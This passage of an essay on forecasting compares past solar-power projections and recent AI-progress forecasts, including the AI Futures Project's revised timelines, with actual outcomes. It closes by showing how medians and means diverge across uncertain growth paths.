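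The agency's scenario with stronger climate policies was also far too low. In the IEA's *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?*, written after the 2018 outlook, that scenario has China, the United States, the European Union, India and Japan together installing about 120 GW a year by 2030. The first four alone installed about 580 GW in 2025, according to IEA PVPS. Greenpeace, which had no reason to understate solar's growth, also underestimated it in scenarios published from 2007 to 2010.

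In the same article, the IEA calculated that if yearly installations, which had reached 97 GW in 2017, continued their exponential growth of 27% a year, they would pass 200 GW in 2020 and 2,100 GW in 2030. The agency described this as a massive scaling up beyond anything seen before, and warned that without stronger policies the market might stagnate or decline.

Extending the 27% line gives 656 GW for 2025. IEA PVPS put the actual figure at 698 GW, which includes some estimated installations. The IEA's own count was 605 GW, as reported in pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). The extrapolation that the IEA argued against was therefore about halfway between the two counts. This was partly luck, because the line was 36% too high in 2020 and 46% too high in 2021, before installations nearly doubled in 2023.

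The US Energy Information Administration first overestimated the growth of solar power, then underestimated it. The Breakthrough Institute found that its 1990 outlook projected solar supplying nearly 0.7% of American electricity by 2010, about ten times the actual share. The agency's 2000 outlook projected barely 0.02% for 2020, but the actual share reached 1.3% by 2016. The agency said its later forecasts were too low because it had assumed that temporary tax credits would expire on schedule and had not foreseen how fast the price of solar cells would fall.

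Solar growth may now be slowing. Annual installations grew 93% in 2023, 28% in 2024 and 16% in 2025, and TaiyangNews' *Global Solar PV Installs Hit 664 GW In 2025; 8% Drop Ahead* reports a forecast that they will fall in 2026. TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* reports that the IEA's 2025 outlook has installations averaging 540 to 650 GW a year up to 2035, which is again close to the latest level. The IEA could be right this time, but that wouldn't make its earlier forecasts any more useful, because anyone who predicts a plateau every year will eventually be right.

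### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

Most recent AI forecasts, like the solar ones, underestimated progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts by several groups with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public expected far less progress than occurred. AI experts came closer but still expected too little. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

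| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | Reached 3 hours in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
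| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

After joining a forecasting panel in August 2025, Todd predicted that models would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel, but models came close to the 2030 figure more than three years early.

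Todd gives two reasons for such misses. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often picked a number halfway between the old pace and the new one. Todd also thought of progress in percentage points, but an improvement like the one that doubles a model's score from 2% to 4% can take another model from 10% to 20%, not just to 12%.

Not every forecast was too low. Todd and most others correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by this point. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high.

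The ranking of the groups is less reliable than the direction of the error. All these forecasts cover one short period of unusually fast progress, which favours whoever expected the most. If AI had stalled in 2025, the same scoring would have favoured the superforecasters. The errors are also related, since better reasoning models raised scores in mathematics and programming and probably brought in revenue too. The half a dozen wrong answers may therefore mostly reflect a single wrong assumption about the pace of AI.

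The 2022 tournament's forecasts covered a somewhat longer period. On four questions about AI tests, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Superforecasters put the chance of AI reaching a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts put it at 8.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, expecting machines to capture 30 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as was actually captured, so general caution doesn't explain their errors on AI.

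AI forecasts have also badly overestimated progress. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In the tournament, accuracy on short-range questions had no consistent link to views on long-range risks, so a good record since 2022 is weak evidence that someone's forecast for 2040 will be accurate.

### The moving dates of the AI Futures Project

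In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI takes over AI research during 2027. Todd points out that the authors considered this the single most likely path, but their median date was later, so they thought events would probably go more slowly.

By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues judged that events had moved 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario. They gave separate forecasts for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

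| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Twelve weeks later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their dates earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. It focused on a more advanced milestone, AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could have only one of the two. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had put the chance of this arriving before 2029 at 50%. By November every author thought it would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. The main reason was METR's estimate of how much progress at Anthropic had sped up, from which they calculated that AI was speeding up progress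 by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their August model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

Good forecasters change their medians when they get new evidence. In August, all three had given at least a 10% chance to an Automated Coder by mid-2027, and the ranges in the table were wide enough to allow for their later revisions. Someone who had read only the median dates would have had no warning of those revisions.

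The 4% probability is more troubling. Either the model was too confident, or METR's estimate, which is itself uncertain, is too high. Lifland and colleagues mostly assume the model was too confident and have begun looking for the faulty part, but they haven't reached strong conclusions. An event with a 4% chance should happen about once in 25 tries, so a single surprise doesn't prove the model was too confident, but it is a reason to widen the model's forecast ranges.

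In August the project used three methods to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive, based on time horizons, coding speed-ups and revenue. They gave similar dates, which the forecasters took as a somewhat encouraging sign of robustness. In November most of their simple extrapolations again gave fairly similar dates, between July 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement was less reassuring than it had seemed, because several of the extrapolations rely on METR's report or on Anthropic's figures about its own work, and a correction to either could move several dates at once.

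### Stating uncertainty across several paths

A forecaster can list several possible paths and give each a probability instead of predicting a single date. The table does this for a quantity that starts at 1, such as a time horizon measured in multiples of its present length. The doubling times come from METR's long-run trend and, roughly, its recent one. The probabilities are illustrative, and Lindy's rule or a model of the causes could supply better ones.

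| Path | Weight | Level after two years | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 1/4 | 1 | Never |
| Doubling every 7 months | 1/2 | 11 | 23 months |
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 1/4 | 102 | 12 months |

The median level after two years is 11, because the middle path covers everything from the 25th to the 75th percentile. The mean is much higher:

¼ × 1 + ½ × 11 + ¼ × 102 ≈ 31

The fastest path contributes about 25 of the mean of 31. If a sceptic cut its weight from 1/4 to 1/10 and moved the difference to the middle path, the mean would fall to 17 while the median stayed at 11. So two people can agree on the most likely outcome but differ by almost a factor of two on the average, only because they give the fastest path different chances.

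For dates, the slowest path has the most effect on the average instead. The median time to grow tenfold is 23 months, but the average is infinite because growth on one path never reaches tenfold. Similarly, Lifland gives a 10% chance that an Automated Coder will not have arrived by 2070, which pulls the average date well past the median of 2030.

Which number to use depends on the decision. Someone offering an even bet needs the median. A power company whose costs rise in proportion to the quantity needs the mean, 31, although none of the three paths leads to it. A government preparing for the consequences may care most about the outcome of 102, even though its probability is one in four.

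Real growth could also change pace partway. A quantity that doubled every 3.6 months for one year and then stopped growing would end the second year at about 10 times its starting level. A quantity that doubled every seven months throughout would end that year at almost the same level, but it would be on course to reach about 35 times the starting level a year later.
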